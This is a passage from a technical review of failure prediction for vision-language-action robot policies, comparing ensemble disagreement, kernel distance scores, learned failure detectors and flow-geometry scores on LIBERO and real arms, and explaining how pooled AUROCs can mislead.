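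Success rates also drop sharply on benchmarks that systematically reword instructions, such as LIBERO-Para, which rewords those of the Goal suite. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), policies that succeed in 97% to 99% of rollouts with the standard instructions succeed in 46% to 76% with the reworded ones. The CoBoVLA policy, which separates language understanding from control, drops from 91% to 81%.

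Keller and colleagues tested SmolVLA with strong paraphrases and with synonyms for all the object words. They compared it with a second SmolVLA whose training included these kinds of changes.

| Instruction | Ordinary policy | Policy trained on such changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 79% |
| Object words replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |
| Strong paraphrase | 13% | 58% |

Both policies performed equally well with the original instructions, so the ordinary policy had learned the motions and failed because the wording changed. The second policy did better on reworded instructions, but it was trained on the same kinds of rewording that the test used, so its 58% may not carry over to other kinds.

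*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces such failures to the connection between the language model and the action part. The researchers ran the original and reworded instructions under identical conditions. Replacing one internal feature removed 96.8% of the difference in predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. The language model had kept enough information about the task, but the action part had used it incorrectly. In these tests, a large difference between actions was a sign that the policy had trouble with the reworded instruction, not with the original one.

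How useful a disagreement alarm is therefore depends on who writes the instruction. If an engineer always uses the wording from training, the robot may be about to succeed even though most rewordings would fail, and their disagreement would cause a false alarm. If a visitor asks in their own words, that wording may make the policy fail, and disagreement with other wordings would be a good reason to pause.

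In that second case, changing the instruction may help more than raising an alarm. Watts and Cui had a language model derive 10 to 20 rules from the success rates of many wordings, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Before each rollout, another model rewrites the instruction once, following these rules. On twelve tasks not used to derive the rules, this raised π0's success rate for convoluted and natural requests by a relative 16% to 27%. π0.5's success rate on the LIBERO tasks it was fine-tuned on rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. The method requires no ensemble and no extra computation once the robot is moving.

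### How other scores react to new wordings

Rephrased instructions can also test uncertainty scores that compare models with different weights. Römer and colleagues wrote four increasingly distant versions of each LIBERO-10 instruction and gave each version to both members of their SmolVLA ensemble. As the wording moved away from the original, success fell and velocity-field disagreement (VFD) rose. Unlike in a prompt ensemble, both members always received the same wording, so VFD reflects the difference in their weights.

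The most distant versions, however, change the content of the request as well as its style. "Place the dairy products in the basket" replaces a request for cream cheese and butter, and "transfer the soup cans to the basket" replaces one for alphabet soup and tomato sauce. Part of the rise in VFD may therefore come from vaguer or altered requests. The result is also an average over tasks at five levels of rewording, so it does not show that VFD can identify which individual rollouts will fail.

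Keller and colleagues measured how well VFD and two kernel scores separate observations with a changed instruction from unchanged ones. The kernel scores measure how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations in a single policy's internal representations. An AUROC of 1 in this table means that the score separates changed from unchanged observations perfectly, but it doesn't indicate whether the rollout fails.

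| Change to the instruction | VFD | Kernel score, action head | Kernel score, vision-language part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the rollout** | | | |
| One typo in a word that names no object | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Object words replaced by synonyms | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Strong paraphrase | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Object words replaced by pronouns | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German translation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
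| Another task's instruction, objects absent | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| **During the rollout** | | | |
| Strong paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Another task's instruction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Negation ("do not") | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

All three scores react strongly to unfamiliar wording, but they do not measure how much the meaning has changed. VFD has an AUROC of 0.90 for a strong paraphrase during the rollout, which keeps the task the same, but only 0.63 when "do not" is added, which reverses the request. The two members probably both carry on with the task much as they would without the negation.

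Another kernel score is computed from the instruction alone, before the policy combines it with the images. It detected every new wording perfectly, including the typo, but its AUROC for a familiar instruction from another task was 0.50, no better than chance. It cannot detect that the instruction names objects missing from the scene. The scores in the table can, because they also use the images. A prompt ensemble might also miss this mismatch if all the rewordings lead the robot to the object it usually picks up.

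### Do rewordings work as a failure signal?

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. Li and colleagues came closest, running OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT with several wordings of the instruction per call. In one version, the robot executed the medoid, the action chunk closest to all the others. Unlike an average, a medoid is always a chunk that the policy proposed. Versions that used the rewordings only for monitoring or only to decide when to intervene had no measurable effect on the standard LIBERO suites.

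That null result is weak evidence against the idea. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeds in 97.2% of rollouts on the Spatial suite, so no method could add more than 2.8 percentage points. With 500 rollouts, the researchers could not detect an effect smaller than 2.6 points, so they might have missed the benefit of even a nearly perfect method.

Watts and Cui compared their single rewrite with a method that generates several rewordings and actions at every step and uses a trained verifier to choose among them. In their tests on π0, the verifier method multiplied the computation without improving on the unmodified policy. The verifier selects the best action rather than detecting failure, so this result does not rule out using disagreement between actions from different wordings as a warning of failure either.

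## Do the scores predict failure, or only recognise tasks missing from training?

Much of the evidence for velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is that it is higher on tasks where a policy often fails. This could be because VFD detects trouble in particular scenes. A simpler explanation is that the ensemble members may disagree on tasks missing from their training, and a policy usually fails at those tasks. Keller and colleagues looked into this when they repeated Römer and colleagues' experiment.

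### Counting demonstrations instead of estimating uncertainty

Keller and colleagues trained SmolVLA with three random seeds and tested it on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Three of these tasks were in the initial training data and seven were not. Römer and colleagues had chosen this split to get tasks at which the policy had different levels of skill. Without the three tasks in its training data, the policy never succeeded at any LIBERO-10 task.

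Keller and colleagues tested each policy before it received new demonstrations and again after ten rounds that each added five randomly chosen demonstrations. In each test, they ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting scenes per task, or 1,500 rollouts in all. They computed the scores from the starting scene alone.

They also included a reference that ignores the scene entirely. If the training data contain $n_k$ demonstrations of task $k$, every scene in that task gets the score

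$$u_k = \frac{1}{1 + n_k}$$

A task without demonstrations scores 1, and a task with 49 scores 0.02. The table compares this count-based score with the others. The kernel scores (distance from the training demonstrations) and ACE need only one policy, while VFD and generative uncertainty compare two. The correlations are averages over the two stages of training, while the AUROCs come from the policies after ten rounds.

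| Score | Rank correlation with failure, across tasks | Failure AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration count | 0.82 | 0.50 (by construction) |
| Kernel score, vision-language part | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Kernel score, action head | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Generative uncertainty | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| ACE | 0.43 | near or below 0.50 |

The count did at least as well as every learned score. Its lead over VFD is small compared with the variation between seeds, so it may not be real. But a score can reach a correlation of 0.75 without any information about individual scenes.

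Before the new demonstrations were added, the policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts on the three practised tasks and almost never on the other seven. Any score that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with success.

Even ACE partly separates tasks with demonstrations from those without, because the sampled actions spread more widely on the latter. Its rank correlation with the demonstration count was 0.64 at this stage. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, ACE's correlation fell to 0.21 while VFD's was still 0.82, so VFD tracks the amount of training data much more reliably.

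Recognising poorly covered tasks is useful in itself, because a robot in a new kitchen has no list of how many demonstrations cover each request, and VFD does not need one. It also helps to decide which demonstrations to collect. When Römer and colleagues used VFD to choose tasks, SmolVLA's final success rate was 11 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen tasks. Using VFD to choose the starting scene within a task added only about three points. Neither Römer's team nor Keller's tried requesting demonstrations for the tasks that had the fewest, which would have been a good comparison where the counts are known.

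### How a score can ignore the rollout and still have a high AUROC

Once the robot has started a task, its operator already knows which task it is and needs an alarm to predict whether this attempt will fail. A single AUROC over many tasks does not measure how well a score does that.

Suppose a policy attempts ten tasks, ten times each. It succeeds eight times on each of the three tasks it was trained on and never on the other seven, which is close to the situation before the new demonstrations. An uncertainty score is 0 for every rollout of those three tasks and 1 for every other rollout.

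There are 24 successes and 76 failures, which make 1,824 pairs of one failure and one success. In 1,680 pairs, the failure comes from an unpractised task and correctly has the higher score. In the other 144 pairs, both rollouts have a score of 0, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{1{,}680 + 72}{1{,}824} = 0.96$$

Within each practised task, however, all ten rollouts have the same score, so the score cannot distinguish the two that will fail from the eight that will succeed, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

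*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of language models that solve problems step by step, gives the general relation:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both rollouts come from the same task. In the example, only 48 of the 1,824 pairs do, so $\lambda$ is 2.6% and the pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks.

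Software agents that run on language models have the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, report that more than 99.93% of pairs in their data compare different tasks or different models. A reference predictor that used only task difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Monitors that used the early part of a run reached 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, though the signal grew stronger later in the run. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a difficulty score reached 0.92 on pooled coding tasks, while predictors that used the agent's run reached 0.62 to 0.63.

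### How much of the outcome is chance?

Within tasks, VFD's AUROC is 0.55 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.60), only slightly better than guessing. This may be because there was little to predict. To check, Keller and colleagues divided the variance in outcomes into three parts.

Part of the variance lies between tasks, because the policy is better at some than at others. Another part lies between starting scenes of the same task, because the policy consistently succeeds from some scenes and fails from others. The rest lies between repeated rollouts from the same scene. Fresh noise changes the motion slightly each time, and a small difference can decide whether the gripper holds a cup or knocks it over.

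Before the new demonstrations, differences between tasks explained 71% to 76% of the variance, and reproducible differences within tasks explained only 3% to 7%. After ten rounds, differences between tasks explained 27% to 37%, and reproducible differences within tasks explained 20% to 25%. The remaining 44% was variation between rollouts from the same scene.

No score computed before the robot moves can predict that last part. Three rollouts from one scene start with the same images and instruction, so they get the same score, even if two succeed and one fails. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that monitor their own competence, notes that failures in normal setups often come from slipping contacts, blocked views or control errors that build up. A score can reflect these problems only after they begin.

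Chance does not fully explain the weak results, though. Suppose the probability of success varied evenly from 0 to 100% across the starting scenes of a task. A third of the variance within the task would then be reproducible, roughly the proportion that Keller and colleagues measured after ten rounds. A score equal to each scene's true probability of success would reach an AUROC of 0.83. Running the policy once from each scene and using the result to predict the next rollout would give 0.67. By this rough estimate, chance rules out an AUROC near 1, but a score could still do much better than 0.55.

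Another test by Keller and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They handed the most uncertain scenes to a stronger policy and measured the benefit on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight. With all scenes ranked together, VFD scored 0.48 and the demonstration count 0.52. When they handed over the same share of scenes from each task, VFD scored only 0.07 after ten rounds. Choosing scenes by the result of one earlier rollout of each policy scored 0.27, so there were reproducible differences between scenes that VFD did not detect.

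The scores also rank scenes within a task differently. The rankings from VFD and the kernel score from the vision-language part had a correlation of 0.81 across all scenes, but only about 0.26 within tasks. With three rollouts per scene, the outcomes are too noisy to show which ranking is more useful.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

The standard LIBERO starting scenes within a task differ little, so they may be a poor test of a score that should react to unfamiliar situations. Keller and colleagues therefore created larger differences. They trained new SmolVLA policies on all ten tasks, so that no task was missing from the training data, and took ten starting scenes per task. They used each scene unchanged and in twelve altered versions, which included dimmer light, image noise, a shifted camera, a partly hidden target, a black wrist-camera image and a reworded instruction.

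The policies succeeded in 79% of rollouts without changes and 58% with them. Within tasks, the failure AUROC was now 0.75 for VFD, 0.76 for the kernel score from the vision-language part and 0.79 for the kernel score from the action head. All three scores can therefore distinguish situations within a task when the situations differ enough.

It is less clear how finely the scores distinguish failures from successes, because the outcome now depends largely on the kind of change, as it did on the task before. The policies never succeeded with a black wrist image, and they usually failed with the strong paraphrases and object synonyms discussed earlier. Under the other nine changes, their average success rate was about 73%.

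A yes-or-no score that recognised just these three changes would flag about half of the failures and 5% of the successes. Its AUROC would be about 0.72, almost as high as VFD's. This estimate is approximate because it uses success rates averaged over tasks. The comparison also unfairly favours the yes-or-no score, because VFD had no information about which changes are harmful. VFD's result is still an achievement, but it does not show whether VFD can predict which scenes will fail under the same change.

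### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

Mild noise on both camera images did not measurably reduce success. A kernel score computed from the wrist image alone still distinguished noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.82. The score correctly detected unfamiliar images, but an alarm based on it would have interrupted a policy that was still performing well. VFD was less sensitive to the noise, with an AUROC of 0.59.

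The opposite error also occurred. Some changes to the objects in the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points, yet the kernel score from the action head detected them only moderately well. The changes it detected almost perfectly had effects ranging from a loss of less than 20 points to complete failure.

The changes that VFD and the two kernel scores detected more clearly also tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 across all the changes. But a robot that stops whenever something looks unfamiliar will still stop needlessly in some scenes and carry on and fail in others.

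Asking for help may also fail, because the helper may be no better. Keller and colleagues handed the altered scenes to a second policy whose training had included the same kinds of change. With a black wrist image, the second policy succeeded in half of the rollouts, while the original always failed. With the shifted camera, both policies did similarly badly, and with the partly hidden target, the second policy did nine points worse than the original. Even a perfect estimate of the original policy's uncertainty would therefore not have shown which scenes were worth handing over.

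### What follows for studies that pool ten tasks

These results all come from one small policy architecture in one simulator, with ten target tasks and three seeds. Keller and colleagues say that other policies and real robots remain untested. They also point out that they chose the input changes themselves, and that three seeds give only a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. Any conclusion about larger policies is therefore an inference from their findings.

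The inference matters most for Lee and Har's random weight changes. For π0.5, they report one AUROC per LIBERO-PRO suite, computed from 500 rollouts over ten tasks, and no figures within tasks. If each task had 50 rollouts, at most a tenth of the pairs of a successful and a failed rollout come from the same task. Their average AUROC of 0.866 could then reflect an AUROC of only 0.55 within tasks, if the AUROC between tasks were 0.90.

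Their π0.5 policy had already learned all ten tasks in each suite, so missing demonstrations cannot produce such a difference between tasks, but the shifts might. If moving the objects makes π0.5 fail every rollout of some tasks and few rollouts of others, a score that recognises the affected tasks will have a high AUROC. But Lee and Har take the highest score over the whole rollout, so their method can also react to events such as a cup slipping, which VFD on the starting scene cannot. Their result may reflect prediction of failures, recognition of difficult tasks or both.

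The small test with the black cup on a real arm used only one task, so differences between tasks cannot have raised its AUROC of 0.862, though rollout length may have.

Recognising unfamiliar tasks is also less likely to explain the results of Römer and colleagues, who set a separate failure-alarm threshold for each task. A score that is constant within a task would flag either all of its rollouts or none, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. VFD reached 0.79 in LIBERO-Plus. Recognising the kind of change made to a task could explain some of this, since the success rate ranged from 34% with a moved camera to 64% with a new object layout. But the average success rates imply that flagging the three most harmful of the six kinds of change would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.62. VFD therefore seems to detect more than the kind of change, although differences in severity and rollout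 length could account for part of the gap.

Keller and colleagues recommend that future studies report a reference such as the demonstration count, give within-task results separately and repeat rollouts from the same scene. Lee and Har could do part of this with their existing 6,000 rollouts, by computing an AUROC for each task that has both successes and failures.

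## Can one ordinary pass through the policy do as well?

Running part of a policy several times is worth the extra computation only if it gives better warnings than the signals from a single ordinary call. Besides an action chunk, one call produces embeddings of the images and the instruction, and a flow-matching policy also computes a velocity at every step between noise and action.

Researchers have built uncertainty scores from these by-products in several ways. Keller and colleagues measure how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations. *SAFE* trains a detector on earlier successes and failures. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine a distance from the training data with a check on whether successive action chunks agree. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* measures how much the velocity changes as the policy turns noise into an action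 chunk.

| Score | Data needed | Suitable policies | Added time per call | Ensemble among the baselines | Repeated sampling among the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel score | Training demonstrations | Any with accessible embeddings | Not measured on a robot | Yes, two policies | Yes, ACE |
| SAFE | Successful and failed rollouts | Any with accessible embeddings | Under 1 ms | No | Yes, 10 samples |
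| VLA-FAIL | Fine-tuning demonstrations | Those whose successive chunks overlap | 1 to 3 ms | No | Yes, 32 samples |
| Flow geometry | None | Flow-matching policies only | Practically none | No | Yes, up to 32 samples |

To serve as an alarm, each of them also needs some successful rollouts from which to set a threshold.

### Distance from the training demonstrations

The kernel score compares the embedding $z$ of a new observation with stored embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$ from the training demonstrations. The similarity of two embeddings is

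$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. With $k_z$ for the list of similarities between $z$ and the stored embeddings, and $K$ for the matrix of similarities among the stored ones, the score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k_z^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_z$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant, 0.001 or 0.01 in these experiments. With only one stored observation, this simplifies to $u(z) = 1 - k(z, z_1)^2/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 at the stored observation itself, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$, 0.98 at $2\ell$ and 0.9999 at $3\ell$. Storing a second, identical observation would leave the 0.63 almost unchanged, so the score measures coverage and not the number of recordings.

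The formula is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The posterior describes infinitely many smooth functions that all pass close to known values at the stored points but can differ elsewhere, and the score is their variance at $z$. The score therefore measures the disagreement of an infinite ensemble without running any of its members, but those members are generic smooth functions of the embedding, not robot policies. The variance also doesn't depend on the known values, so the calculation doesn't use the demonstrated actions.

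Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA. One uses the final embeddings of the vision-language part, averages them over each camera and over the instruction, and appends the robot's state. The other uses the action head's last internal values at the ninth of ten flow-matching steps, always starting from the same noise. Neither changes the policy or needs training.

For decisions made before the robot moves, they stored one observation per demonstration, about 1,500 in total. Scoring during a rollout requires later frames too, and storing every tenth frame gave about 10,000 observations. The similarity matrix then has 100 million entries, or 400 MB in single precision. Its size grows with the square of the number of observations, and the time to factorise it grows with the cube, so a much larger dataset would need an approximation. The software must also recompute all the stored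 embeddings after every round of fine-tuning.

### One policy against two

The table shows each score's computing time and usefulness. The computing time per round includes updating the second policy, if there is one. The referral value measures the benefit of handing uncertain scenes to a stronger policy, where 0 means no better than choosing scenes at random and 1 means as good as the best choice in hindsight.

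| Score | Policies | GPU-minutes for 500 scenes | GPU-minutes per round of new demonstrations | Success after 75 requests | Referral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel score, vision-language part | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 65.7% | 0.50 |
| Kernel score, action head | 1 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 61.8% | 0.51 |
| Generative uncertainty | 2 | 13.8 | 44.6 | 64.4% | 0.42 |
| VFD | 2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 61.9% | 0.48 |
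| Random choice | 1 | – | – | 54.7% | 0 |

With three training runs, the differences between VFD and the kernel scores are too small to show which is better. That is still a good result for the kernel scores, because the less compute-intensive one needed about 15 GPU-minutes over 15 rounds, while VFD needed 15 GPU-hours, including the initial training of the second policy.

The procedure succeeded in choosing demonstrations partly because it never requested the same one twice, since a demonstration's score drops almost to zero once it is in the store. All 75 of its requests produced new demonstrations, compared with an average of 69 for VFD, 63 for generative uncertainty and 46 for random choice. A rule against repeated requests would have helped the other methods, and Keller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of avoiding repeats from that of better selection.

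The factor of 50 in scoring time also overstates the likely difference on a robot, where the reduced two-member version of VFD adds only 32 to 89 ms per call. The kernel score from the vision-language part should still be faster, because the policy already computes those embeddings and only the comparison with the store is extra. The action-head version, however, repeats nine steps from fixed noise. At about 14 ms per SmolVLA step on an RTX 5090, these would take roughly 130 ms if run separately, which is longer than the two-member alarm takes. Running them in one batch with the policy's own steps would remove most of the delay.

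### When the embedding hides the difference

A kernel score can only detect differences that the embedding preserves. Suppose a policy has learned to lift ceramic cups, and nothing in its training required it to distinguish them from paper ones. If both have the same embedding, a paper cup gets a score near zero, and the robot may crush it. This problem is called feature collapse. Averaging over image tokens can also hide differences. If an unfamiliar object changes 3 of 60 tokens, the overall average moves by only 5% of the average change in those three.

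One test shows this kind of failure. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 cm, the kernel score from the vision-language part had an AUROC of 0.50 for detecting the error, no better than guessing, and VFD reached 0.62. A kernel score that used only the robot's state reached 1.00. The vision-language score probably did worse because the state supplies only eight of the 2,888 numbers in the larger embedding.

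Separate kernel scores for each camera, the instruction and the state take little enough computation to run together, and they can indicate which input is unusual. When the wrist image was black, the score for the untransformed wrist-camera tokens detected the change perfectly, while the scores for the other inputs stayed at 0.50. A technician could use that information, which plain ensemble disagreement doesn't provide, to check the wrist camera.

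Some training methods keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones in the embedding, but they would require retraining the policy, and Keller and colleagues left SmolVLA unchanged. They chose the settings of their kernel scores informally and did not compare these scores with simpler distances that would need equally little computation.

### Learning what failure looks like

Distance from the demonstrations indicates that a scene is unfamiliar, which need not mean that the robot will fail. *SAFE* addresses this by training a detector on failures. It takes an embedding $e_t$ from the policy's last layer at every call and passes it through a network $g$ with only two layers. The score is a running total,

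$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

where the sigmoid function turns each output into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. It needs one label per rollout, not the moment when things went wrong, and takes less than a minute on an A100. Another version replaces the sum with a small recurrent network.

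The detector has to work on tasks outside its training data, so that people don't have to collect failures for every new request. In LIBERO-10, it was trained on 210 rollouts of seven tasks and tested on the other three. SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robot setups, had three training tasks and one test task per robot. The table gives the AUROC on the unseen tasks.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
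|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable action token | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Variance of ten action samples | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| STAC, ten action samples | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Cosine distance to stored rollouts | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Token probabilities do worst, although they need no extra computation. Drawing ten samples works better, but in each column at least one score from a single call does about as well or better. The cosine distance is competitive, but it too needs failure data, because it subtracts the distance to stored failures from the distance to stored successes.

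These figures have fewer alternative explanations than many others in this field. In LIBERO, the researchers cut all rollouts of a task to the length of its shortest one, so the detectors could not score well just by measuring elapsed time. In SimplerEnv, every rollout of a task lasts equally long and each robot has only one unseen task, so neither elapsed time nor differences between tasks can have produced the 0.85.

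Results on a real arm were much weaker. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. SAFE was still the best method on unseen tasks, but no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64. They suspect that failures in such varied tasks have too little in common. The false-alarm rate also exceeded the permitted level on three of the five benchmarks, because the thresholds came from other tasks.

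The need for failures is a serious drawback. When *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* retested SAFE with only 16 successes and 16 failures, SAFE caught between 23% and 83% of failures across eight simulated settings, at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. With three successes and three failures on a real robot, it caught 38%.

### Unfamiliar features and inconsistent plans

VLA-FAIL needs no failures. Its feature distance uses the internal values $f_h$ from which the policy's last layer computes the action at position $h$ in the chunk. A pass over the fine-tuning data supplies their mean $\mu_h$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_h$, and the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance in the chunk:

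$$\max_h\, (f_h - \mu_h)^\top(\Sigma_h + \lambda I)^{-1}(f_h - \mu_h)$$

For a single feature with mean 10 and variance 4, a value of 16 has a squared distance of $36/4 = 9$, ignoring the small $\lambda$. The same deviation would give a smaller distance if the feature had varied more in training.

In a flow-matching policy, these internal values also change with the random noise, so Seligmann and colleagues compute them from one fixed noise sample at the first step. For random network distillation on π0.5, using these fixed-noise features instead of features from random noise raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.49 to 0.73.

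The other score, action chunk consistency, compares the part of a chunk that the robot did not execute with the new chunk that replaces it. If the old chunk would have put the gripper at 12 cm at a certain moment and the new chunk puts it at 14 cm, the mismatch is 2 cm. This is divided by how far the gripper moves during the overlap, so the normalised mismatch is 0.1 if the gripper moves 20 cm and 1 if it moves 2 cm. The score is averaged over the overlap and the three spatial directions, then smoothed over time, since a successful robot may also change its plan once. The alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold.

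The researchers tested π0.5 and X-VLA on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task, and on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are justified, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The figures for the real tasks are averages of the per-task results. An uninformative score would get an area about equal to the failure rate, which differs between columns, so the columns cannot be compared.

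| Score | Samples | X-VLA, real | π0.5, real | X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 32 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 32 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Chunk consistency | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Feature distance | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| VLA-FAIL, both combined | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Chunk consistency is close to STAC with a single sample. The single sample did better than 32 samples in three of the four columns, so drawing the extra samples did not reliably improve this kind of signal.

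Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combination because it was among the best methods on nearly every task. But on average, chunk consistency alone was slightly more accurate in all four columns. Adding the feature distance can make detection faster. For X-VLA in LIBERO-Plus, a measure of detection delay that also penalises missed failures fell from 0.27 with chunk consistency to 0.18 with the combination. For π0.5, this measure did not improve. An engineer with a π0.5 policy might therefore do well to start with chunk consistency, which needs neither stored data nor access to the network.

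Neither score catches a failure in which the robot's features and plans both look normal. This can happen when the robot stops halfway without hesitation or carries out the wrong instruction in a familiar scene. Chunk consistency also becomes unusable if the robot executes each chunk to the end, because consecutive chunks then don't overlap.

### How straight is the path from noise to action?

The flow-geometry score uses only velocities that a flow-matching policy computes anyway. If a scene allows exactly one action chunk, the ideal path from noise to that chunk is a straight line with constant velocity. If several chunks are possible, the policy first heads for their average and changes its velocity as it commits to one of them. With velocities $v_1, \dots, v_p$ from the first $p$ steps, and $\bar{v}$ for their average magnitude, the score, called denoising acceleration, is

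$$\frac{\|v_2 - v_1\| + \|v_3 - v_2\| + \dots + \|v_p - v_{p-1}\|}{\bar{v}}$$

Suppose a robot can pass a bottle equally well on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1. An ideal policy that starts from noise at 0.1 and takes four steps has velocities of −0.10, −0.06, 0.12 and 2.83, because it drifts towards the middle before turning right. Its score is 3.8. If all demonstrators had passed on the left, the velocity would be constant and the score would be zero.

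The score can therefore replace action sampling with less computation, but it has the same limitation and can't replace an ensemble. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* accordingly calls the measured spread aleatoric in its appendix. Paths also bend in unfamiliar scenes, but this has been observed in trained networks and does not follow from the theory.

Across twelve combinations of policy and benchmark, the rank correlation between the score over the full path and the spread of resampled chunks ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Stopping before the last steps usually raised the correlation, because small errors have a large effect on the velocity there. One path can also miss spread that several samples would reveal, because the path stays straight if the possible chunks differ only in a direction at right angles to it.

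Denoising acceleration, used as an alarm, caught an average of 69% of failures across eight simulated settings and one real robot, at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. SAFE caught 64%, ACE 58% and STAC 57%. Denoising acceleration also varied less across settings than most of the other methods, although its results ranged from 40% to 94%. The 94% comes from the real two-armed robot. Many of that robot's failures were staged, for example by removing a tray or covering a camera, and may have been easier to detect than ordinary mistakes.

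The alarm adds up excess scores over time, so long rollouts have more chances to cross the threshold. For π0.5 in LIBERO, successes lasted 15.5 policy calls on average, while failures lasted 28, 30 or 52. The researchers consider this an advantage of adding up the scores, but part of the detection rate may reflect rollout length.

Because the score is a sum over parts of the action, it can be computed for each arm separately. When an operator covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's alarm sounded after 1.2 seconds and the right arm's after 16.5. In another case, a simulated robot turned on the wrong stove burner and the score stayed low throughout, because the policy had misinterpreted the instruction but its uncertainty about the motion was low.

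### What several passes can still add

Kernel scores and feature distances measure how far an input is from the demonstrations, while an ensemble measures how much its members' predicted actions differ. A new tablecloth may move a scene far from the demonstrations even though every plausible policy would make the same motion, so ensemble members can still agree. Conversely, a plug 2 mm to the left of its socket may have nearly the same embedding as an aligned plug but need a different motion. The kernel score is always near zero close to a stored observation, but ensemble members may disagree there about which way to push.

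Römer and colleagues' real-arm test supports this argument, since VFD stopped far fewer successful rollouts than the two novelty detectors. But those detectors use embeddings of the observation, and embeddings from later in the network may have lost much of the harmless novelty. Mild image noise, for example, barely raised Keller and colleagues' two whole-policy kernel scores (AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.59), and VFD was at least as sensitive to it.

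The decisive test, comparing these scores with an ensemble as alarms for stopping a failing rollout, is missing. Keller and colleagues compared their scores with an ensemble but did not test them as alarms, and the alarm tests by Seligmann and colleagues and in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* included no ensemble. Running VFD, a kernel score and chunk consistency on the same rollouts would show whether sensitivity to the action is worth a second policy.

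A robot could also combine the two by computing a single-pass score at every call and running a second ensemble member only when that score is high. If one call in ten triggered the second member, the 89 ms it adds in SmolVLA would average about 9 ms per call, although it would still occupy memory and those calls would each take the full 89 ms longer. The threshold for the single-pass score would need to be low, because the second member could cancel false alarms but could not detect a failure that the single-pass score had missed.
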